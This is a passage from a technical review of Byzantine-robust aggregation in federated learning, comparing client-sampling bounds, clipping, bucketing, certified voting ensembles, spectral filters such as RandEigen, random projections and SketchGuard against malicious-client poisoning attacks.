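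Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server needs to draw. Suppose it draws $k$ clients in each of $T$ rounds and sets its robust rule to tolerate $q$ malicious ones, with $q/k$ between $\varepsilon$ and 1/2. The number of malicious clients stays within this tolerance in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

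$$k \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{D(q/k,\varepsilon)}, \qquad D(a,\varepsilon)=a\ln\frac{a}{\varepsilon}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

$D$ measures how unlikely a malicious share of $a$ is in a draw when the true share is $\varepsilon$. A suitable $q$ exists whenever

$$k \ \ge\ \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{D(1/2,\varepsilon)}\right\rceil + 2 .$$

For 1,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 28 clients if 10% are malicious, 60 if 20% are, 150 if 30% are and 634 if 40% are. The total number of clients does not matter unless it is smaller than these figures. Allouah and colleagues also proved that a server cannot reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor without exceeding the permitted chance of failure.

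In one test on the FEMNIST handwriting data, 30 of 150 clients were malicious, and training over 500 rounds failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives 57, which leaves some margin.

To tolerate unlucky draws, the server must discard many benign updates. In another test, with 15 malicious clients among 150, the server drew 26 and had to tolerate 11. A trimmed mean with that setting drops the 11 highest and 11 lowest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining four. DnC would have to drop 11 clients in every round, when on average fewer than three are malicious. The bound on the lasting error that attackers can cause is proportional to $q/k$, which is 11/26, or 42%, here although only 10% of clients are malicious. A larger draw reduces this ratio. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, and 500 rounds, drawing 186 brings the bound to the same order as drawing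 every client.

The same bound falls when clients train for longer before sending their updates, because each honest update then averages many noisy gradients and leaves attackers less noise to hide in. This agrees with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where longer local training helped DnC on uneven data.

### Limiting the damage of one round

If the server cannot draw enough clients to rule out a malicious majority, it can limit what such a majority can do. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, designed a method for this, called Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In an ordinary round it draws a few clients, and each reports how much its gradient changed between the previous model and the current one. The server clips every reported change to the length

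$$\lambda = 2L\,\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert ,$$

where $x_t$ is the model in round $t$ and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. It then combines the clipped changes with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

If $L$ is 10 and the model moved by 0.01, an honest change has length at most 0.1. The server shortens only changes longer than 0.2, so it doesn't alter exact changes reported by honest clients. Even if every client in the draw is malicious, they can shift the estimate by only about 0.2.

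Small shifts could still accumulate over many rounds, so with a small probability $p$ the server holds a larger round, in which clients send whole gradients and the server computes a new estimate from them. This round must include enough clients to keep the malicious ones within the rule's tolerance. If ten clients are malicious and the rule tolerates 25%, the round needs at least 40 clients.

Malinovsky and colleagues proved that training converges even if the server draws a single client in ordinary rounds. But on non-iid data an error remains, and its bound grows as $1/p$. Allouah and colleagues object that the method needs more computation than ordinary training unless $p$ is about one divided by the number of examples per client. For a FEMNIST client with 227 examples, that would multiply the bound by about 227. The permitted step size also shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$.

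Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against malicious clients that follow the protocol until they are a majority of the clients drawn in a round. They trained a simple classifier with 15 honest and five malicious clients and drew four per round, so at least three of the four were malicious in about 3% of rounds. In those rounds, the malicious clients all sent the vector that leads from the current model back to the starting point. The model stayed stuck near its starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it.

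The version for neural networks replaces the changes in gradients with the difference between each client's momentum and the server's previous estimate. Clipping again stopped the attack on MNIST and did no harm under three other attacks. The proof does not cover this version. DnC could serve as the robust rule in this version, but nobody has proved that DnC meets the theorem's conditions for that rule.

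### Averaging small groups first

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) proposed averaging small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule, to help the rule cope with non-iid data. In the original method, resampling, the server produces $n$ averages of $s$ updates each and uses every update at most $s$ times. A later version, bucketing, shuffles the clients and divides them into $n/s$ groups, so each update appears once. The two performed almost equally well, and bucketing reduces the robust rule's computation.

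Take ten clients and a single coordinate. Four honest clients send −1 and four send 1, so the honest average is 0. Two malicious clients also send 1. The median of the ten values is 1, although every value came from the honest range. Now the server pairs the clients at random:

| Pair | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 (malicious) | 1 |
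| 5 | 1, 1 (malicious) | 1 |

The median of the five averages is 0, the correct value. Only 45 of the 945 ways to pair ten clients still give a median of 1. Pairing helps because it reduces the variance among honest inputs from 1 to about 0.43. In general, averaging in groups of $s$ divides the variance by about $s$.

But pairing also raised the contaminated share of the inputs from 20% to 40%. If a third malicious client replaces an honest one, the three malicious clients land in different pairs two thirds of the time and contaminate three of the five averages. If each sends 1,000, the median is about 500. Without pairing, three malicious clients out of ten could not have moved the median outside the honest range.

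*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing may not reduce the differences between honest updates in a given round, because the shuffle can put similar clients together, and that bucketing can multiply the malicious share by $s$. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave consistently smaller errors in its tests.

He et al. tested pairing on MNIST, with images sorted by label so that clients held different digits. Five of the 25 clients were malicious. Pairing improved almost every rule under five attacks, including one in which all malicious clients copy the same honest client. Under that attack, Krum and the median improved by about 15%, but they reached only 53.2% and 78.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging. Copying an honest client does little harm to an average, so most of the lost accuracy came from the robust rules.

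They also proved a limit that applies however clients are grouped. An honest client with unusual data and a malicious client can send the same update, so the server cannot tell them apart. For any training method, there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least on the order of $\varepsilon\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ is the average squared difference between honest clients' gradients and their mean. If the model is large enough to fit every client's data, these differences vanish as training converges, and the limit no longer applies.

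### Why resampling made DnC worse

Resampling generally made DnC worse on FEMNIST. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's full results, given here as attack impact in percentage points, attacks were stronger with resampling in six of eight cases.

| Attack | Benign updates known: DnC alone | With resampling | Benign updates unknown: DnC alone | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to a rule | 48.1 | 79.3 | 12.7 | 77.5 |
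| Min-Max | 13.8 | 80.5 | 9.3 | 79.1 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 45.9 | 11.7 | 43.4 |
| Adaptive | 78.6 | 77.6 | 10.2 | 70.6 |

Krum and the trimmed mean also did worse with resampling in every comparison, and Bulyan did worse in four of six. One reason is that resampling contaminates more inputs than DnC drops. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do not report the group size or a higher quota of clients to drop, so this example assumes pairs and the usual quota of 12. The server draws 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, and forms 60 pairs in which every update appears twice. On average, about 22 pairs contain a malicious update. Even if DnC ranks the pairs perfectly, it drops 12 and keeps about ten contaminated ones, which move the aggregate by a tenth of the malicious perturbation. A plain average would move by a fifth of the perturbation, and DnC with perfect ranking and no resampling would not move at all.

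Pairing also makes ranking harder. A pair with one malicious member contains half the perturbation, while averaging two honest updates reduces their noise by a factor of only 1.4. Random pairing reduces the variance in every direction by the same factor, so on average it leaves the top direction unchanged. If differences between writers determined that direction before resampling, they still do afterwards. Pairing helps the median because the median depends on how far typical honest values lie from their average, but DnC depends on how the attack compares with honest differences, which pairing does not improve.

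Raising the quota to 24 would fix the first problem but not the ranking. He and colleagues had warned that the robust rule must allow for up to $sm$ contaminated inputs. Their theorem for Krum requires a contaminated share below a quarter, and the share among pairs can exceed that once more than an eighth of clients are malicious. Their tests with 20% malicious clients were therefore outside the theorem too, and those tests did not include Min-Max or Min-Sum. None of this explains why Min-Sum with known updates became weaker.

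### Models that vote

The server can also train many models, each on a different subset of clients, and classify an input by majority vote. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) uses random subsets of $k$ clients and derives a certificate, a proof that a given number of malicious clients cannot change the predicted label for a given input.

Imagine one model for every possible subset. A model whose subset contains no malicious client comes out exactly as it would have without an attack, provided that training is repeatable (with fixed random seeds, for instance). Malicious clients can therefore change at most a share

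$$r = 1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

of the votes. Let $p_y$ be the share of votes for the winning label without an attack, and $p_z$ the share for the runner-up. At worst, every affected model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers $p_y$ by $r$ and raises $p_z$ by $r$. The winner is safe if

$$p_y - p_z > 2r .$$

With 100 clients and subsets of three, ten malicious clients can affect 27.3% of the models, so the winner needs a lead of more than 54.7 percentage points. If it has 80% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the 65-point lead is enough even against 12 malicious clients. With subsets of ten, the same ten malicious clients can affect 67% of the models, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Smaller subsets tolerate more attackers, but each model is trained on less data.

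There are 161,700 subsets of three clients, too many to train a model on each. The server can instead train a random sample of, say, 500 models and estimate the shares of votes, but it has to allow for sampling error. At about 99.9% confidence for each share, the lead in the example shrinks from 65 to about 54 points, which is enough to certify the label against nine malicious clients instead of 12. The certificate then holds with high probability rather than certainty.

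The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and provably stays so. On MNIST, the 2021 method achieved 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also divides the clients into groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote. If the groups do not overlap, the certificate is simpler, because each malicious client can corrupt only one model. Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups of five, and 15 models vote for one label and four for another. Five malicious clients can at most change the vote to 10 against 9, so the first label still wins, but a sixth could reverse the result. There is no sampling error with these groups, and the attackers gain nothing from knowing them in advance.

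Sampling gives a voting ensemble a strict guarantee because a client outside a subset has no influence on that subset's model. (RoSDHB's mask has the same property for coordinates within a round.) A model whose subset includes a malicious client may be completely corrupted, but it still has only one vote. The proof therefore only has to count models, with no assumption about the number of coordinates, the noise in honest updates or the form of the attack. DnC does not get a strict guarantee from sampling because it still averages the coordinates it has not inspected.

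The certificate does not establish whether the original label was right, and it applies only to tasks with a fixed set of answers. Non-iid data weaken it because models trained on different clients disagree more often, which shrinks the winning label's lead.

The amount of training work depends on how the groups overlap. Training 500 models on three of 100 clients each takes 15 times as much client work as training one model on all clients for the same number of rounds. With separate groups, each client trains only one model, so the work does not increase, but every prediction still requires running all the models. The number of groups also limits how many attackers a vote can withstand. With 20 groups, even a unanimous vote is safe against only nine malicious clients. In most tests of DnC, 20% of clients are malicious. To withstand 20 malicious clients among 100, a vote needs at least 41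 groups of two or three clients each, and all the models would have to agree.

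## Checks that use every coordinate at low cost

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sampled coordinates to avoid decomposing the $d \times d$ covariance matrix, which they estimated would take $d^3$ operations. A server with far fewer clients than coordinates doesn't need that matrix, because it can compute the outlier scores from a small table of inner products between client updates.

### The table of inner products

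Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix whose rows are the centred updates. The table $G = XX^{\top}$ has one row and one column per client, and each entry is the inner product of two centred updates. Let $a$ be the vector of length 1 that $G$ stretches by the largest factor, $\lambda$. The top direction is then $v = X^{\top}a/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the projections of all clients onto it are $Xv = Ga/\sqrt{\lambda} = \sqrt{\lambda}\,a$. So the outlier score of client $i$ is simply

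$$s_i = \lambda\, a_i^2 .$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, four benign clients sent (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a malicious one sent (5, 5). After centring, the table is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 2 & -4\\ 1 & 5 & 2 & 4 & -12\\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 1 & -4\\ 2 & 4 & 1 & 5 & -12\\ -4 & -12 & -4 & -12 & 32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $G$ by (−1, −3, −1, −3, 8) gives 42 times that vector, so $\lambda$ is 42. The vector's squared entries add up to 84, so the malicious client's score is 42 × 64/84 = 32. The benign clients score 0.5 or 4.5. The covariance matrix gave the same scores.

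With 50 clients and a million coordinates, filling the table takes $n^2d$ = 2.5 billion multiplications, or half that if the server uses the table's symmetry. Finding $a$ takes on the order of $n^3$ = 125,000 more operations. Decomposing the covariance matrix would take about $10^{18}$. At ten billion operations per second, the first two steps together take about a quarter of a second, while the decomposition would take about three years.

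Krum uses almost the same table, because the squared distance between the updates of clients $i$ and $j$ is $G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$. Spectral filtering of full updates therefore takes about as much computation as Krum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran on full updates.

Repeating the filter adds little computation, because the server can reuse the table after each removal. Twenty passes take a few million operations. The server also doesn't need to hold every full update in memory, because it can compute a table for each block of 1,000 coordinates and add the tables up. The sum is the exact table for all coordinates, so the server can still judge each client on all of them together. With this method, splitting the updates into blocks doesn't reduce the computation, because the blocks' tables also take $n^2d$ multiplications in total.

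This kind of filter catches the concentrated perturbations that DnC misses. For example, if ten identical updates each have a hundred coordinates altered by 100σ, each update shifts by a Euclidean distance of 1,000σ. That is well beyond the 317σ at which identical copies become detectable among 50 clients, so the server detects them in every round. Identical copies with shifts below 317σ can still escape detection.

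### The argument that filtering must be slow

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental to strong robust aggregation. They construct a set of updates in which the honest ones are Gaussian noise and the malicious ones lie along two perpendicular directions, about as far out as the honest ones. Subtracting a strong robust aggregator's estimate of the honest average from the plain average gives a vector that points towards the malicious updates, so the updates that align best with it are malicious. Two perpendicular updates from this group are then enough to find the top direction. These extra steps take time roughly proportional to the size of the input. An aggregator much faster than the best method for finding top directions would therefore yield a faster method for finding them, at least on sets of this kind.

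The argument links the two problems but doesn't determine how long either takes. The main text gives $d^3$ operations for finding the top direction, and a footnote gives about $n^2d$ for approximate methods. The discussion of the construction uses the smaller of the two, which is $n^2d$ whenever there are fewer clients than coordinates. In the paper's CIFAR10 tests, with 100 clients and 1.7 million coordinates, that is 17 billion operations instead of $5\times10^{18}$.

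The construction also assumes that the honest vectors' sample covariance is close to the true one, which requires more vectors than coordinates. With 100,000 vectors of 10,000 coordinates, $d^3$ is $10^{12}$ and $n^2d$ is $10^{14}$, so the inner-product table doesn't save computation and the argument is strong. Federated learning nearly always has more coordinates than vectors.

Even where it applies, the constructed set looks like an easy case. Malicious vectors along the same direction are at most about 2 apart, while honest vectors with a million coordinates are about 1,400 apart, so a server could find the near-copies from very short random summaries.

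Choudhary and colleagues mention two earlier filters whose running time grows almost linearly with $nd$, but consider neither practical. The first relies on an optimisation solver, and they knew of none that worked for large $d$. The second requires the number of directions the attackers use as an input. Even with a suitable solver, the first filter's running time is of order $nd/\varepsilon^6$. With 20% malicious clients, $1/\varepsilon^6$ is 15,625, so the inner-product table would probably be faster for 50 clients.

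### A filter without a fixed threshold

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen, a quasi-linear filter, partly in response to HIDRA, the attack that stays just inside the threshold in every block. RandEigen first compresses each update to about $100\ln d$ numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the coordinates. It estimates the top direction of these short vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix until the top direction dominates. It then removes clients at random, with higher probabilities for those further out, and repeats the process.

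The filter stops when the variance along the top direction changes by less than one part in 100,000 between passes, so the server doesn't need to know the benign variance. It also stops after the usual limit of $2m$ passes, or when fewer than $(1-5\varepsilon)n$ clients remain. At 20% malicious clients, this minimum number of clients is zero, so it doesn't stop the filter from removing too many honest clients. Taken literally, the removal rule removes about 29 of 100 honest clients in a single pass if their updates scatter like Gaussian noise. In the tests, accuracy without an attack fell by less than 2 points, but it could fall further where clients hold different data.

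The table shows accuracy under HIDRA with 20% malicious clients.

| Task | RandEigen | Filtering in blocks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment of short texts (BERT language model) | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the absence of blocks and of a fixed threshold. The absence of blocks probably explains it by itself, so the inner-product filter should detect HIDRA too. An attacker who tuned the perturbation to RandEigen would make it smaller, and the table doesn't show how much damage the smaller perturbation would do.

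For malicious fractions up to 1/12, the bias is at most, on average over the filter's random choices,

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. This doesn't depend on $d$, but at $\varepsilon = 1/12$ it is 116σ. With a threshold of √20σ², malicious updates can add only about 0.6σ. The bound also rises as attackers become rarer, to 903σ at 1%, so it must be far from tight.

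RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per round on the image tasks. Filtering that decomposes a covariance matrix for each block of coordinates took 32 to 42 seconds with blocks of 1,000 and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000. For a million coordinates, RandEigen compresses each update to 1,382 numbers. Doing this for 50 clients takes about 69 billion multiplications, 28 times as many as the exact table. The compression needs fewer multiplications than the table only when there are more than about 1,400 clients.

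### Random projection

RandEigen's compression is a random projection. In the simplest version, each output is the sum of all coordinates with random signs, divided by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of outputs. Client E in the six-coordinate example altered only coordinate 6, by 8. With four outputs, that change adds 4 or −4 to each. The squares of these changes add up to $4 \times 16 = 64 = 8^2$, so the perturbation keeps its length. A random sample of two coordinates would have missed it two times out of three. When a perturbation covers several coordinates, their contributions to an output partly cancel or reinforce one another, so the projection preserves its length only approximately.

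Zuo and colleagues use this to speed up distance-based rules. The server projects the updates, runs a rule such as Krum on the short vectors to get a weight for each client, and applies the weights to the full updates. DnC also evaluates clients on short vectors and averages their full updates, but with projection, every coordinate affects the evaluation.

The projection has to preserve the length of every combination of the updates, because the rule compares the clients with one another and with their averages. All such combinations lie in a space of at most $n$ dimensions, however large $d$ is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every vector $v$ in that space satisfies

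$$(1-\eta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Pv\rVert^2 \le (1+\eta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \quad\text{if}\quad k \ge \frac{18}{\eta^2}\left(n+2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $P$ is the projection and $\eta$ the permitted distortion. For 50 clients, a distortion of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives 72 × (50 + 10.6), or about 4,400 outputs. That is less than half of DnC's 10,000 coordinates, and the result covers perturbations in a single coordinate. For the condition to hold in all of 1,000 rounds with the same overall probability, about 5,400 outputs are enough. A distortion of 0.1 is much more expensive, at about 109,000.

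The convergence theorem starts from a rule whose squared error is at most $C\varepsilon$ times the largest expected squared distance between two honest updates. Projection multiplies this error by at most $(1+\eta)/(1-\eta)$, which is 3 at a distortion of 0.5. Let $V$ bound the variance of an honest gradient, summed over all coordinates, and let $\zeta^2$ bound the squared difference between a client's true gradient and the overall one. For a smooth loss, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, down to a floor of

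$$4C\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\,(V+2\zeta^2) + 2(V+\zeta^2).$$

The second term remains even if nobody attacks and every client holds the same kind of data. In the million-coordinate example, $V$ is a million σ², so the theorem guarantees only that the gradient shrinks to somewhat more than 1,400σ.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients, 4,096 outputs and non-iid data. The table shows results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, when 30% of clients are malicious and use the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA) is another distance-based rule.

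| Rule | Accuracy, full updates | Accuracy, projected | Seconds, full updates | Seconds, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 31.6 | 29.6 | 8.69 | 0.17 |
| Bulyan | 49.7 | 42.7 | 9.13 | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | 54.2 | 54.1 | 2.90 | 0.24 |
| MCA | 54.2 | 54.3 | 1.15 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR10, projection made Krum more than 100 times as fast and changed accuracy by between −4 and +10 points. Changing the number of outputs also moved accuracy by several points, with no clear pattern, so much of this variation is probably chance.

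Bulyan's losses look more systematic. With 30% malicious clients on TinyImageNet and CIFAR100, it usually lost 3 to 7 points when projection was used. The projected version seems to omit Bulyan's final trimming step, because a server that computes one weight per client cannot trim each coordinate separately.

The speed-ups also depend on how the full-update rules were programmed. For a network of 11 million coordinates, computing the exact table of inner products for 50 clients takes about 28 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor should finish in well under the eight seconds measured for Krum. Zuo and colleagues estimate that projecting takes on the order of $nd$ operations, but this omits the number of outputs each coordinate enters. In their settings one entry of $P$ in eight is non-zero, so each coordinate enters 512 outputs, compared with 50 products in the exact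 table. Projecting therefore takes about ten times as many operations as computing the table. Adding clients doesn't reverse this if the server follows the theorem, because the required number of outputs also grows with $n$.

A sparser projection would take less computation. If only one entry in 100 is non-zero, each coordinate enters about 44 of 4,400 outputs. This takes slightly less computation than the exact table, and a change in a single coordinate still affects the outputs. At one entry in 10,000, a coordinate enters no output at all 64% of the time, so the attacker can again gamble that the projection will miss a changed coordinate. The constant 18 in the condition does not account for sparsity, although sparser projections need more outputs for the same distortion.

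Projection doesn't correct the weaknesses of the rule that uses it. In the earlier million-coordinate example, Krum would still select a malicious update after projection, because projection preserves the distances that led to that choice. On TinyImageNet, Krum failed with and without projection when the attackers sent a small reversed copy of the honest average. Coordinate-wise rules such as the median can't use projected updates, because each projected value mixes all the original coordinates.

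A spectral filter would benefit more. If DnC scored clients on 10,000 random projections instead of 10,000 coordinates, the estimated limits for spread perturbations would stay at 94σ and 328σ, but they would also apply to concentrated perturbations.

### Rotating before sampling

The server can also keep DnC's sampling and first spread every perturbation over all coordinates. The randomised Hadamard transform does this in two steps. The server flips the sign of each coordinate at random, using the same flips for every client, and then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix of plus and minus ones. For four coordinates,

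$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the perturbation is (0, 0, 0, 8) and the random step flips only the last sign, the result is (0, 0, 0, −8), and multiplying by $H$ gives (−4, 4, 4, −4). The length is still 8, but any two coordinates now contain half of the squared length. Before the rotation, a sample of two coordinates would have missed the perturbation half the time.

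The sign flips prevent the attacker from exploiting the fixed matrix. Without them, an evenly spread perturbation such as (4, 4, 4, 4) would become (8, 0, 0, 0), which a sample can easily miss. With only four coordinates, half of all sign patterns produce such a concentration. With a million coordinates this practically never happens, and the largest entry after rotation is typically about five times the usual size.

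The matrix's regular structure lets the server apply it with about $d\log_2 d$ additions per client, or 21 million for a million coordinates. That comes to about a billion additions for fifty clients, and computing the table for a sample of 10,000 coordinates takes another 25 million operations. The total is somewhat less work than the exact table, and with 500 clients the saving would be roughly twentyfold. The server still averages the original updates, so it does not need to reverse the rotation.

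### Comparing sketches before sending models

Compression saves more when it also reduces what clients have to send. In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) propose SketchGuard in *Screen Before You Fetch*. Each client compares a short summary of a neighbour's model with a summary of its own, and downloads the full model only if the two are close enough.

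The summary is a Count Sketch. It assigns each coordinate at random to one of 400 buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up the signed values in each bucket. This takes one addition per coordinate, and altering a single coordinate changes its bucket's total by the full amount. Two equal and opposite changes cancel if they land in the same bucket with the same sign, which has a 1 in 800 chance of happening. In the tests, such a pair passed the comparison 20 times out of 16,660, close to that rate.

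An attacker who knows the compression in advance can add an arbitrarily large vector to its update without changing the summary, because any linear map from $d$ numbers to fewer than $d$ turns some non-zero vectors into zero. Rangwala and colleagues state this as a theorem for every linear compression, which includes random projections, rotated samples and DnC's coordinate sample. The theorem does not apply to the exact table of inner products, because the server computes it without compression.

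SketchGuard closes this gap by making every client commit to its model before anyone draws the random assignment. Each client does this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint. Clients then recheck every downloaded model at full length and ban senders whose models don't match their sketches. A central server gets the same protection against prediction by making its random draw last, as in DnC.

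Rangwala and colleagues also replaced the sketch with a sample of coordinates. The table shows the test error on handwritten characters when 30% of clients were malicious and clients did not recheck the full models. An error of about 0.29 means the attack had no effect.

| Summary | Change hidden from a known map | Model 5% outside the permitted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, public coordinates | 0.940 | 0.293 |
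| Coordinates drawn after commitment | 0.292 | 0.858 |
| Count Sketch drawn after commitment | – | 0.682 |

Drawing the coordinates late stopped the hidden change, but the distances estimated from the sample were so noisy that 53% of the models just outside the limit passed, compared with 18% with the Count Sketch. The hidden change covered coordinates outside the old fixed set, so a new sample was bound to include some of them. The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker who alters only a few coordinates and hopes the sample misses them.

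Rechecking the full models brought the error back to 0.29 in every case. With 30% malicious clients, SketchGuard transferred 70% as much data as a full exchange, but without an attack it did not reduce data transfer and made rounds about 21% longer. It also accepts whatever the underlying distance rule accepts. When attackers placed their models at 80% of the permitted distance, the error was about 0.91 with or without sketches.

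The table below compares the methods for 50 clients and a million coordinates. Computation is given as the approximate number of additions or multiplications per round, excluding the final averaging. All the compressed methods require a random draw that attackers can't predict.

| Method | Cost | What it can miss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC, one pass on 10,000 coordinates | 25 million | Anything outside the sample, updates shielded by a decoy, small spread perturbations | None that covers the sample |
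| Repeated filtering with the exact table | 2.5 billion | Spread or concentrated perturbations too small for 50 clients to reveal | Bias independent of $d$, if the server knows a limit on the benign variance |
| RandEigen | 69 billion | The same, plus some loss from compression | Average bias independent of $d$ for up to 1/12 malicious clients, with large constants |
| Distance-based rule on 4,096 random projections | 26 billion | Whatever the rule misses on full updates | The rule's own squared-error bound times $(1+\eta)/(1-\eta)$, with high probability |
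| DnC on 10,000 coordinates after rotation | 1.1 billion | Updates shielded by a decoy, small perturbations of any shape | Lengths approximately preserved with high probability, but no bias bound |
| Distance limit on Count Sketches of 400 numbers | 50 million | Models inside or just outside the limit, rare cancellations | Distances approximately preserved with high probability, and exact after a full recheck |
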